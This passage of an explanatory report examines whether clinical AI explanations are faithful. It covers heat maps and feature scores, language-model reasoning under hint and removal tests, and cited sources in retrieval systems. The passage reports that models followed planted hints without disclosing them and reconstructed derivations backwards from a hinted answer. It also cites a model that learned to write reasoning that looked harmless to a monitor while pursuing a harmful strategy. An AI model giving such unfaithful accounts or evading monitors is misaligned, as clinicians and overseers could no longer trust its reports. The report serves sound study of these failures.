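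LIME did worse than random scores in three of the nine combinations of network and task. SHAP and Integrated Gradients beat random scores in all nine, and Integrated Gradients beat SHAP in seven. LIME used only 200 altered copies per patient, so it might have done better with more. To establish faithfulness, a vendor would still have to run a test like this on its own model rather than just name a respected method.

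Computing time also matters. Fan and colleagues estimate that SHAP would take 300 hours to explain all 137,778 predictions in the mortality data, or about eight seconds each. That speed is acceptable for one patient but slow for an audit of a whole hospital.

Removing inputs, like editing a model's written reasoning, can change the output simply because the altered input is unlike the model's training data. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, notes that filling removed areas with a fixed value can distort the results. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* ran a related test on chest X-rays, gradually revealing each image in the order given by the map. Grad-CAM scored 0.594, below the 0.683 for a random order, although its maps looked well focused and did better on another measure. The paper advises caution with both the test and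 the maps.

### Comparing heat maps with radiologists

Researchers can also check whether a map highlights the disease. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes a 2022 study in which Adriel Saporta and colleagues tested seven widely used heat-map methods. Radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays, and the team compared the maps with those outlines. A separate group of radiologists marked the same images as a human benchmark. According to a summary in *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, Grad-CAM did best, but all seven methods differed significantly from the human benchmark. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was widest for small or complex-shaped findings.

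This is a good reason not to use a heat map to locate a small tumour, but weaker evidence that heat maps misrepresent the classifier, because a map that misses the disease may correctly show that the classifier relied on something else.

Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, tested Grad-CAM heat maps on 1,345 mammogram views that contained known cancers. Dense breast tissue looks white on a mammogram, as many cancers do, and can hide them. The brightest point of the heat map fell on or within 5 mm of the cancer in 44% of views of dense breasts and 58% of other views. About half of that gap came from differences between the cases, mainly because cancers in dense breasts more often appeared as tiny specks of calcium. The rest was not statistically significant after Jaheen corrected for the number of tests.

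Jaheen then digitally replaced each cancer with tissue resembling its surroundings and ran the classifiers again. Relative to replacing other parts of the breast, this lowered the malignancy score less in dense breasts than in less dense ones, so the classifiers relied less on the cancers in dense breasts. They were also worse at telling malignant from benign in those breasts. The poorer heat maps therefore partly reflected poorer classification. The images were scans of old film from a single collection, so the result needs repeating on modern digital mammograms.

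### When two methods disagree

Different methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 of them had often encountered this. The researchers then compared six methods on four non-medical datasets. One of their models used seven facts about a defendant to predict the risk of reoffending. For several defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked those facts in broadly opposite orders. In a follow-up study, participants had to choose between conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

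In clinical papers from 2026, agreement between feature-scoring methods ranges from close to almost none. *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* found that SHAP and LIME shared one to four of their top five inputs, depending on the model and the stage of disease. In *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis*, both methods gave the same top three. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* compared SHAP, LIME and permutation importance, and the highest correlation between any two rankings was 0.11, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

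The diabetes result is less alarming than it looks because the two methods measure different things. Permutation importance shuffles one input across all the patients and measures how much accuracy falls, so it describes the model's performance across a group, whereas SHAP describes one prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that disagreement means little until someone has checked that both methods explain the same output and use the same baseline. This is sound advice for a data scientist, but a doctor who sees one chart cannot make the check and won't know that another method would have ranked a different input first.

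Sonna and Grastien propose abductive explanations as an alternative to scores. An abductive explanation is a smallest set of the patient's features that guarantees the same decision, whatever the values of the others. Suppose the sepsis model triggers an alert at a risk of 0.25, and the table above covers every possible patient. A lactate of 4 then triggers the alert at either age, so "lactate 4" is a complete explanation. From it, the reader can correctly predict what the system would do for a 50-year-old with the same lactate, which SHAP scores do not allow. If the threshold were 0.40, the explanation would need both lactate and age. The guarantee is much harder to compute for large networks, and the explanation still contains no medical reason.

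### Should validation replace explanation?

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that current explanations cannot justify a decision about an individual patient. They wanted hospitals to rely on thorough validation instead. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) summarises the critics' case before answering it. The critics argue, following Rudin, that a separate explanation can only approximate an opaque model. They add that explaining an output does not justify it.

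The critics are right that a good trial, as with lithium, would give a doctor a much better reason to act on the sepsis alert than a feature-score chart with lactate at the top. But validation usually reports how a system performs across a group, and a good average could hide the apixaban system's failures on patient charts that mention an earlier dose. Validation also does not record why the system recommended 2.5 mg for one woman.

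Hatherley and colleagues accept that the explanations are approximate but argue that they can still be useful, as simplified scientific models are. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* quotes a version of this argument based on the ideal gas law, which is not strictly true of any real gas but still helps people understand gases. The comparison is too generous to SHAP, because engineers know roughly the pressures and temperatures at which the gas law breaks down, while a doctor looking at a SHAP chart faces the problem Rudin raised without any such guide.

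Hatherley and colleagues also reply that explanations can help users predict how a model's output will change with its input. The sepsis scores help only partly. From them, a user could correctly predict that a lower lactate would reduce the model's risk estimate, but would underestimate the reduction. Hatherley and colleagues cite some studies in which explanations helped users and others in which they increased over-reliance, so the user studies do not resolve the disagreement. They recommend combining explanations with information about how developers built and tested the system. This is sensible, but the test results would still provide most of the justification for a decision.

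*“Just” accuracy?* raises a different objection to relying on validation, which is that fairness requires explainability when software allocates medical resources. A patient refused an intensive-care bed could use the displayed reasons to challenge the decision. They would help her only if they were the actual basis for the decision, so the objection supports faithful explanations rather than whatever a current method produces.

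The explanations also need validation. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a systematic review, found that no study using SHAP, LIME or a similar method had comprehensively tested its explanations with clinicians.

### Finding faults and monitoring models

Feature attribution is more useful to the people who test and maintain a model than to doctors treating patients. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues studied a network that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays and found that it could also identify the hospital an image came from. Heat maps showed that the network was using the corners of the images, where radiographers place metal markers. An investigator can follow up such a lead with a perturbation test, covering the marker to see whether the prediction changes. LIME might similarly have pointed an investigator to the phrase "on low-dose apixaban" in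 the referral note.

However, a model can have problems that its heat map does not show. Hatherley and colleagues report that later work by Adebayo's team found that explanations may fail to reveal misleading patterns that nobody suspects.

Scores can also be worth collecting over many patients, even when no single score is reliable. Jaheen could compare groups of mammograms even though many individual maps missed the cancer. Averaging reduces random errors but not a consistent bias in the method, which is why Jaheen also tested networks with random weights. The gap between dense and other breasts disappeared in those networks' Grad-CAM maps, so the mapping method alone did not produce it. The safety framework proposed for the NHS would collect explanations before and after launch, and it would be more convincing if it included such controls.

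Hospitals can use the same approach to detect drift, meaning a change over time in the patients, the data or the way the model handles them. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* proposes comparing the distribution of scores in new data with that in earlier data. Suppose a laboratory switches from reporting lactate in mmol/L to mg/dL, which makes every number about nine times larger. The sepsis model's lactate scores would shift, and the hospital could investigate before it knew which patients had developed sepsis. The individual scores need not be faithful for this, as long as the software calculates them the same way, with the same baseline, each month. A shift may have a harmless cause, such as more elderly patients in winter, so someone still has to find out what changed.

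## Does a language model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

A language model can give a series of medical reasons in plain English, which feature scores can't. For the breathless man, it might write that he has a fever and a cough, that the X-ray shows a patch on his lung, and that pneumonia is therefore the most likely diagnosis. A doctor can check each step against the chart, but she can't tell from the text whether those steps produced the answer. Researchers have tested this in several ways and often found that the text left out something that affected the answer, or that the answer stayed the same when they removed a stated reason. But some of the medical experiments are weaker than their headline figures suggest, mainly because the answers might have changed anyway.

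### Why the text can differ from the computation

A language model chooses each fragment of text through many layers of arithmetic, and each layer does many calculations at once. Barez and colleagues argue that written reasoning, which runs one sentence at a time, can describe at most one of several parallel routes to an answer. To work out 24 ÷ 3, for example, a model might simultaneously recall the answer, recognise 24 from the eight times table and calculate the division, but its explanation will usually give only one of these.

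In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's Claude models added 36 and 59. Part of the network did the addition, while another part looked up the approximate sum of a number near 36 and a number near 60. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. People usually explain addition that way, so a model trained on their writing is likely to do the same, however it does the arithmetic itself.

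Training does not necessarily make a model's written reasoning reflect how it reached its answer. Barez and colleagues describe an attempt to penalise inconsistent explanations during training, which only partly worked. In another experiment, developers rewarded a model for reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor, and the model learned to write such reasoning while still pursuing a harmful strategy.

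However, some problems take too many steps for a model to solve without writing anything down. The model then uses its earlier lines as working memory, so the text is part of the computation. Barez and colleagues accept that reasoning on such tasks may be more faithful. They also point out that some models solve more problems when they can write meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, before answering. Part of the benefit of written reasoning may therefore come from the extra computation rather than from what the words mean.

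### Five kinds of test

| Test | What the researcher does | How it would work for the apixaban patient |
|---|---|---|
| Hint injection | Adds a suggested answer and checks whether the reasoning mentions it | Add "the cardiologist suggests 2.5 mg" to the chart |
| Removal | Deletes a fact or concept that the model cited and asks again | Delete her age |
| Corruption | Cuts or alters the written reasoning and has the model continue from it | Change "under 60 kg" to "over 60 kg" in the reasoning |
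| Causal mediation | Attaches reasoning written with a hint to the same question without the hint | Copy reasoning written with the referral note onto a chart without the note |
| Internal attribution | Traces or alters the activity inside the model | Suppress the internal signals that represent the earlier dose |

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models a subtle hint by writing prompts with several solved examples in which the right answer was always in the same position, such as option B. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the same option for the next question, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and instead gave reasons for whichever option the models had chosen.

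In the same year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues edited the written reasoning itself. The earlier example of the deleted line about the square root of 144 comes from their work. They also found cases where models reached the right answer after a mistake in the written steps, which suggests that something other than those steps produced the answer.

Later models mentioned planted answers more often in their written reasoning, but still left many out. Yanda Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a planted answer about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both are reasoning models, which developers train to write out long reasoning before they answer.

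Planted hints are artificial, but Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found similar problems without them. In one type of error, a model corrects a mistake without saying so. For example, it calculates the long side of a triangle as 16 instead of 13, then uses 13 a few lines later. On hard competition problems, models sometimes made a nonsensical leap and still gave the correct solution.

Many researchers nevertheless treat written reasoning as an explanation. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers on chain of thought from April 2024 to June 2025 and used a language model to classify them. In 21.7% of the papers, the method or safety argument depended on the reasoning being faithful, and this share did not decline over the period. The figure does not measure how often the reasoning is unfaithful.

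### Hints in medical questions

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam. One experiment added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" when B was wrong.

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
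| Accuracy without a hint | 92% | 86% | 89% |
| Chose the wrong answer in the hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Fall in accuracy, in percentage points | 65 | 69 | 74 |
| Explanation mentioned the hint | Almost never | 51% | Almost never |

Claude's explanations were more open about the hint than the other models' were, but Claude followed it about as often as they did. The researchers searched for acknowledgements by keyword, so they may have missed subtle ones. The test is also rather blunt, because a user who types "the correct answer is B" is almost giving an instruction.

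The team also repeated Turpin's experiment with answer positions, but the examples barely swayed the models. When the examples favoured B but B was wrong, the models chose it for only 1% or 2% of questions. A weakness in one generation of models may therefore disappear in the next, so a vendor needs to test the version it sells.

MedOmni-45°, a 2025 benchmark by Kaiyuan Ji and colleagues, uses seven kinds of hint to measure a model's accuracy, whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint, and whether it resists a misleading one. According to Afolabi and colleagues' summary, no model combined strong performance with safety. Ji and colleagues call the acknowledgement measure "faithfulness", but a model can mention a hint and still give an incomplete account of how it reached its answer.

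#### False information in the chart

A hospital is more likely to face a misleading note than a planted exam hint. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, give the example of a mistaken diagnosis that staff copy from one progress note to the next until it looks like confirmed history. The researchers added one false sentence to each of 8,627 medical questions, either invented clinical evidence for a wrong answer or a bare assertion that the wrong answer was correct.

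The bare assertion led all three tested models to the wrong answer more often than the invented evidence did. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong answer in 21% of cases with the invented evidence and in 49% with the assertion. An assertion from an authority raised GPT-5.4's rate of wrong answers by 71 percentage points, while one from the patient raised it by only 4. This is worrying for the apixaban system, because a referral note from another clinic looks like an authority and states a dose without giving a reason.

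For 1,153 of the questions, Linzmayer and Elhadad compared the model's reasoning trace, the working it writes before answering, with the response shown to the user. The traces mentioned the false sentence in 81% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and the type of false sentence, but the responses mentioned it in only 7% to 90%. The responses were particularly likely to omit a bare assertion, and when they did, the model had adopted the wrong answer in 61% to 88% of cases.

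These high rates for traces are compatible with Chen's low ones because the studies counted different things. Chen measured how often a model acknowledged an answer that had influenced it, while Linzmayer and Elhadad also counted traces that mentioned the false sentence and rejected it. Even a trace that mentioned the sentence and followed it could give unrelated reasons for the answer.

Even so, traces may help a hospital catch errors. Linzmayer and Elhadad gave a second language model some guidance on spotting corrupted reasoning and asked it to flag answers that false information had influenced. When it could read an open model's traces, it caught 78% of these answers and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. With the responses alone, it caught at most 32% at the same false-alarm rate. An incomplete trace can still be useful for this if it contains enough signs of trouble.

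### Removing the evidence a model cites

Afolabi and colleagues also asked each model for up to five reasoning steps, each supported by an exact quotation from the question. They then blanked out the quoted passages in the question, one at a time, and asked again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. They call this removing reasoning steps, but they edited the question, and the model could write new reasoning each time. The experiment therefore tests whether the answer depended on the cited evidence.

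One of the questions describes a baby with repeated infections, pale skin, silver hair and unusual white blood cells, which together suggest Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disease. Without the silver hair, the other clues still point to the same disease, so an unchanged answer does not show that the model ignored the hair. In their review of ways to score clinical reasoning, Jiang and colleagues object that the test cannot distinguish an unnecessary step from a redundant one. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that the test misses interactions between steps.

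The apixaban rule illustrates the problem. Suppose the patient is 82, weighs 58 kg and has a creatinine of 1.6 mg/dL. She meets all three criteria for a lower dose but needs only two. If a researcher removes any one of them, a rule engine will still recommend 2.5 mg, so none of the three will count as causal, even though the engine checks them all and its trace is completely faithful.

#### Did removing evidence improve the answers?

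Afolabi and colleagues also measured damage, the rate at which removals made right answers wrong, and rescue, the rate at which they corrected wrong ones. Damage minus rescue was −28 percentage points for ChatGPT, −16 for Gemini and −4 for Claude. The researchers treat these negative results as likely evidence that the reasoning was unfaithful. But only ChatGPT's result is statistically distinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −54 to −2), since the intervals for Gemini (−40 to 7) and Claude (−16 to 9) both include zero.

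Even ChatGPT's rescue rate is uncertain, because it is based on only the 8 questions out of 100 that the model first answered wrongly. A model is often least certain about the questions it gets wrong, so ChatGPT might have corrected some of them on a second attempt with nothing removed. Average accuracy also fell by 1 to 5 percentage points for all three models, so the removals probably spoiled more answers than they corrected.

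#### A score for cited concepts

Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on six models with 150 MedQA questions. Each model answered a question and listed the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers removed each concept from the question in turn, asked again, and calculated a causal faithfulness score:

CFS(q, m) = |{c ∈ C : A(q \ c) ≠ A(q)}| / |C|

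Here C is the set of concepts that model m cited for question q. A(q) is the model's original answer, and A(q \ c) is its answer after the researchers removed concept c. The score is the share of cited concepts whose removal changed the answer.

In the paper's example, a newborn has a cleft palate, a small jaw and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini chose the answer that fits DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic condition, and cited five concepts. The answer stayed the same when the researchers removed the baby's facial features or the mother's substance use. It changed when they removed the heart defect, DiGeorge syndrome or hypoparathyroidism (underactive parathyroid glands, which the syndrome can cause). Because removing three of the five concepts changed the answer, the score was 0.60.

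But DiGeorge syndrome is the model's conclusion, and the case printed in the paper does not name it, so it is unclear what the researchers removed for that concept. The model also changed its answer to this question after one of three rewordings meant to preserve all the clinical details.

Bolla and colleagues report that only 23.3% of cited concepts across all six models were "causally necessary", although their scores for the individual models average 25%. They did not subtract the changes that would have occurred even if nothing had been removed. However, they also asked each question ten times and tested three rewordings, so the paper contains figures for a rough comparison.

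| Model | Repeat runs that differed from the usual answer | Rewordings that changed the answer | Concept removals that changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM | 27% | 51% | 28% |
| GLM-4.7 | 17% | 30% | 28% |
| MiniMax | 9% | 14% | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 16% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8% | 14% | 33% |
| MedGemma | 4% | 10% | 23% |

For OpenBioLLM, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax, removing a cited concept changed the answer no more often than rewording the question did. Some concepts that the researchers counted as causal may therefore have had no effect. Removal had a clearer effect in the other three models, especially DeepSeek-R1. The comparison is approximate because the paper does not state whether the removal test used the same randomness setting as the repeat runs.

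Instability may also explain the paper's "correctness paradox". Wrong answers scored 0.398 and right answers 0.212, so models seem to reason more faithfully when they are wrong. Bolla and colleagues suggest that models may reach right answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. A simpler possibility is that models are less certain of their wrong answers, so any disturbance is more likely to change them. Scores were also lower where a model answered more consistently, which fits either explanation.

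The cited reasons were even less stable than the answers. When a model answered the same question ten times, the concepts it listed in two runs overlapped by only 3% to 13% on average. Some of that difference may be in the wording. But an investigator who asks the system for its reasons after an incident may get a different list from the one the doctor saw.

### Editing the question and the reasoning

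In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) checked whether a model's written reasoning changes when the case changes. They edited medical exam questions by reversing the severity of a condition, negating a finding, or changing a patient's age or sex. After 72.9% of these edits, the reasoning did not mention the new detail and the answer stayed the same.

The researchers changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about acute mountain sickness and gave the same answer. This is good evidence of a problem, because the reasoning misstated the question.

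The 72.9% figure is weaker evidence because it also includes cases where the reasoning left out the new detail without stating anything false. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and judged that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them. The models were therefore usually right to keep their answers, and an explanation can reasonably omit a detail that does not affect the answer. The lowest rate, 26%, came from Meditron-7B, which answered only 24% of the questions correctly, so a model can evidently do well on this measure by answering erratically.

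Xu and colleagues also corrupted the reasoning by deleting steps, changing their order or replacing a decisive word, then had the model continue from the altered text. Typical accuracy barely changed, and it did not fall when the models answered without writing any reasoning. The model still had the original question, so it could solve it again without using the damaged text. These results suggest that the models, most of which were small, did not need written reasoning to answer exam questions. Exam results may underestimate how much models need it for long, complicated hospital cases.

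An edit that should change the answer is easier to interpret. Jiang and colleagues describe MamaBench, which contains 217 pairs of cases in maternal and child health. The cases in each pair differ by one fact that changes the correct diagnosis, so giving the same diagnosis for both is an error. Correcting the apixaban patient's weight from 58 kg to 63 kg should also change the answer. A vendor could generate thousands of such pairs from a dosing label, but this would be harder for an open differential diagnosis.

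Jiang and colleagues' review covers six aspects of clinical reasoning. Five are how a system frames the patient's problem, follows events over time, responds to changed facts, weighs diagnoses and treatments, and expresses uncertainty. The sixth, faithfulness, had the weakest coverage.

The review also describes a study by Du and colleagues in which models preserved the original level of diagnostic uncertainty in fewer than half of cases. Some turned a "possible" finding into a definite one. A system that changed the triage nurse's "?pneumonia" to "pneumonia" would mislead the doctor even if it cited the nurse's note.

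### Does leaving out a hint make the reasoning unfaithful?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that hint tests confuse unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. No short text can list everything that influenced a model, so the reasoning may describe real steps and still leave out the hint. They tested this on non-medical questions with three kinds of hint: a suggestion from a Stanford professor, an answer in hidden metadata, and black squares marking the answer.

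In their main tests, at least 80% of the chains that switched to the hinted answer did not mention the hint. The researchers then generated many chains for each question and estimated the probability that at least one of k chains would mention it:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of chains that switched to the hinted answer, c is the number of those that mentioned the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains from n. With the professor's hint, one small model reached nearly 90% with 16 chains, while two others stayed below 50%. With the other two hints, extra chains made little difference for the small models.

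The 90% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because if every chain had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 attempts would produce at least one mention about 89% of the time. The apixaban patient's doctor reads only one chain, so the relevant figure for her is 13%. An investigator could make better use of the result by running the system 16 times and searching all the chains for factors that the original chain did not mention.

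#### Can reasoning carry a hint without naming it?

Zaman and Srivastava's stronger evidence comes from causal mediation, which separates two ways a hint can affect an answer. It may act directly, or it may first change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. Let x be the question and c the reasoning that the model writes for it. With the hint, these become xₕ and cₕ. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, the average effects are:

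Direct effect = E[p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)]

Indirect effect = E[p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)]

Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 without the hint. Adding the hint to the question but keeping the reasoning written without it raises the probability to 0.30, so the direct effect is 0.20. Leaving the hint out but using the reasoning written with it raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.50, so the indirect effect is 0.40. In this example, the hint affects the answer more through the reasoning than directly, even if the reasoning never mentions the hint.

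The researchers analysed only chains that did not mention the professor's hint, and they found an indirect effect of the hint in all three small models on every set of questions. The unmentioned hint had therefore shaped reasoning that helped produce the answer. However, the language model that judged which chains mentioned the hint did so poorly, with 36% precision and 31% recall. The researchers repeated some of their other faithfulness tests on chains that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

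Linzmayer and Elhadad found a similar effect in 40 medical traces from a small open model. Each trace had reached the planted wrong answer without mentioning the false sentence. The researchers cut the traces at different points, attached the opening part to the question without the false sentence, and let the model finish. The wrong answer typically reached a probability of 50% about a third of the way through traces written with invented evidence, but nearly three-quarters of the way through those written with a bare assertion. The later point may partly reflect models' frequent tendency to settle on an answer late, which the study could not rule out because it had no matching traces written without a false sentence.

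Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission does not prove the stated steps had no effect on the answer. An auditor should still count an account as unfaithful if it leaves out a factor that helped determine the recommendation. Suppose the nurse's "?pneumonia" leads the system to focus on the breathless man's fever and pass over his knee operation, but the system's account doesn't mention the nurse's note. The fever did contribute to the answer, but the doctor still doesn't know why the operation received so little attention.

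Barez and colleagues reply only briefly to Zaman and Srivastava. They accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but maintain that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is still dangerous. They could make a better reply using their own completeness condition, because a hint that changes the model's answer is a critical factor, and reasoning that omits it is therefore incomplete.

### Looking inside the model

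Researchers can also examine the network itself, not only the text. In Lindsey's study, a trigonometry question included the hint that the answer was 4, and the model wrote a derivation that ended in 4. Tracing the model's internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint to an intermediate value of 0.8 that would lead to 4. A reader of the derivation would have assumed that the calculation ran forwards.

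Zaman and Srivastava also used a rougher method called the logit lens, which converts activity in the middle of the network into the words that activity makes most likely. They applied it to reasoning that never mentioned the Stanford professor. Words from the hint appeared internally near "answer" and around turning points such as "however". This shows that traces of the hint were present, but not that they caused the answer, so Zaman and Srivastava also ran the mediation test.

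Researchers have done little of this work on clinical reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues included one medical example, about a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and abdominal pain. The model had to choose which other symptom to ask about. They found internal signals for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, although the model had not named it. Suppressing those signals changed the symptom the model chose. The experiment showed that the diagnosis affected the model's next question, but it did not compare the internal process with a written explanation.

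Jiang and colleagues found no clinical study that had measured the difference between a model's internal and written reasoning. They may have missed some, because one person screened the sources and the team did not keep a complete search log. They identified only one clinical experiment, Afolabi's, although Bolla and Xu ran similar tests.

Internal methods are also far from routine hospital use. The detailed ones scale poorly, as noted earlier, and Barez and colleagues add that methods that need less computation give only coarse or correlational results. Both kinds require access to the network's internal activity, which a hospital does not have when it sends a patient's data to a commercial model over the internet.

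### What providers let users read

Access to the written reasoning is limited too. Linzmayer and Elhadad report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold the full traces of their frontier models. Users see the response and sometimes a summary of the reasoning. The summary can omit parts of the trace, so it is even further removed from the computation.

The monitor that caught 78% of corrupted answers needed the full trace, so a hospital using one of these commercial models could not run it during patient care. The hospital also could not store the full trace in the patient's record for later investigation. A vendor that builds its product on such a model may not have the trace either, so its contract with the hospital cannot promise the full reasoning unless the company that runs the model agrees to release it.

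Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, avoid this problem. Linzmayer and Elhadad could read the full traces of gpt-oss-120b and of a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1. A hospital that runs such a model can also keep the exact version for later tests. But even a full trace may not be faithful. The hospital would also have to weigh better access against any difference in medical accuracy.

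Companies also publish system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. If a card showed that a model's reasoning mentioned planted hints in 80% of tests, the figure would help compare models. It would not establish the rate for referral notes in a particular hospital, or whether the model's reasoning about one patient left out something that influenced its answer.

### Auditing one patient's recommendation

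The table assumes that the vendor displays a model's written reasoning beside its recommendation and has full access to the text.

| Requirement | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Contemporaneity | Possible | The model can write its reasoning with the answer, but the vendor must save that text and not ask for a new explanation later |
| Integrity | Not supplied | Someone can edit the saved text like any other file |
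| Recorded inputs | Not supplied | The reasoning mentions only some of what the model received |
| Recorded versions | Not supplied | The vendor must store the model, its instructions and its settings separately |
| Support for each step | Varies | A reader can check each claim, but the model may have invented or misread a fact |
| Faithfulness | Not established | Reasoning often omits factors that changed the answer, and a good average does not certify one chain |
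| Independent verification | Partial | An outsider can check the medical reasons, but needs repeated access to the same version to test faithfulness |
| Usability in the time available | Varies | A short account is easy to read, but a full trace may be too long |

An investigator with the saved chart and the same model version can still learn what affected one patient's dose without relying on the written reasoning. Suppose she first runs the unchanged apixaban chart 20 times, and the system recommends 2.5 mg every time, although the patient weighs 63 kg. She then deletes the referral note, runs the edited chart 20 times, and gets 5 mg in 18 of those runs. This is strong evidence that the note led the system to recommend the lower dose for this patient.

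Her task would be harder if she didn't suspect a particular item. If the chart has 200 items, deleting each one in turn and repeating every test 20 times takes 4,000 runs. She may also need to delete items in pairs, in case either of two is enough to produce the answer. Testing all 19,900 possible pairs would take another 398,000 runs. In practice she would start with the most likely causes, such as old doses and other people's opinions.

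It would be much quicker to ask the model whether it would have recommended a different dose without the note, but its answer would be poor evidence. Jiang and colleagues cite research by Zeng and colleagues in which models often wrongly predicted how a change to the prompt would affect their output.

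## Do assistants that cite sources make their answers checkable?

Several assistants now search the medical literature before answering and put references beside their sentences. This makes many individual facts easy to check, because a doctor who has no time to delete items from a chart and rerun a recommendation can still open a link. The references are usually real when the assistant has searched for them, but they often don't support everything in the answer. Even when a reference does support a sentence, the assistant may not have used it to write that sentence.

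### How retrieval-augmented generation works

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a design in which a language model first fetches documents and then writes an answer from them. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, describe the standard version. Developers choose a collection of documents, such as guidelines and journal articles, and split them into short passages. A program converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. When a doctor asks a question, the program converts that too and looks for the passages most like it, usually by cosine similarity:

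similarity(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

Here q is the question's vector and p is the passage's. A score of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. The score measures how similar the texts are, so an outdated edition of the right guideline can score as highly as the current one.

Some systems then re-rank the best matches with a second program. The system puts the top passages and the question into the model's prompt, and the model writes its answer. Either the model or another program attaches the citations.

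An error can occur at any of these steps. The table shows how each step might go wrong for the apixaban patient if the vendor added retrieval to its system.

| Step | Possible error |
|---|---|
| Writing the query | The system searches for "apixaban dose, atrial fibrillation, age 82" and leaves out her weight |
| Retrieval | It finds a passage that lists the three criteria but not the line that says she must meet two |
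| Ranking | A page about dosing after hip surgery comes out ahead of the label |
| Writing the answer | The model has the right passage but follows the referral note, which is also in its prompt |
| Attaching citations | The program links to the label because the label contains "2.5 mg" |

In every row, the doctor could see the same screen: a dose, a reason and a link.

Kim and colleagues measured how well each stage worked. Eighteen medical experts assessed answers to 200 questions, half from real patients and half in the style of the US licensing exam. GPT-4o and a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, answered every question with and without retrieval. Only 22% of the top 16 passages retrieved for each question were relevant, and each set covered on average a third of the facts needed for a correct answer. The models also selected poorly from these passages. 41% of the passages GPT-4o cited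 were relevant, and it did not use about half of the relevant passages in its prompt.

The 22% figure may slightly understate how well retrieval worked, because some questions may not have 16 relevant passages anywhere in the collection. The coverage figure is more worrying, since one good passage can supply several facts. Retrieval also made the answers slightly worse overall, lowering GPT-4o's factual accuracy by up to 6%.

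When the researchers filtered out irrelevant passages and rewrote the search queries, Llama's score on one set of exam questions rose by 12% and GPT-4o's by 3.4%. Both models are now old, and a commercial product may search much better. But using retrieval is not in itself evidence of accuracy, so a hospital should ask for the vendor's results with and without it.

### Does the source exist?

A model that writes references from memory can invent them. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, asked five models 1,200 medical questions and requested sources. For the four models without web access, between 41% and 69% of the web addresses they gave worked. An internet archive showed that very few of the dead links had ever worked, so the models had made most of them up. For GPT-4 with web search, 99% of the addresses worked.

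Newer models can still get references wrong. *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination* (2026) reports that in one test of GPT-5.0, checkers could fully verify about 62% of its journal citations and 36% of its book citations.

Specialised medical assistants seem to have largely solved the problem of fabricated references. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, put 150 standard prompts to OpenEvidence, a question-answering service for clinicians, and examined all 4,979 citations. They confirmed no fabricated references and found attribution errors in three abstracts. They did not check whether the references supported the answers.

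That total works out at about 33 references per prompt. A doctor with a minute to spare could open one or two of them.

A real web page can also change after the assistant cites it. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods* (2026), reviewers had to judge web sources by their content on the day of the review. An investigator who opens the apixaban link two years later may find a revised label, so the record must include a copy of the cited passage as well as the link.

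### Does the source support the sentence?

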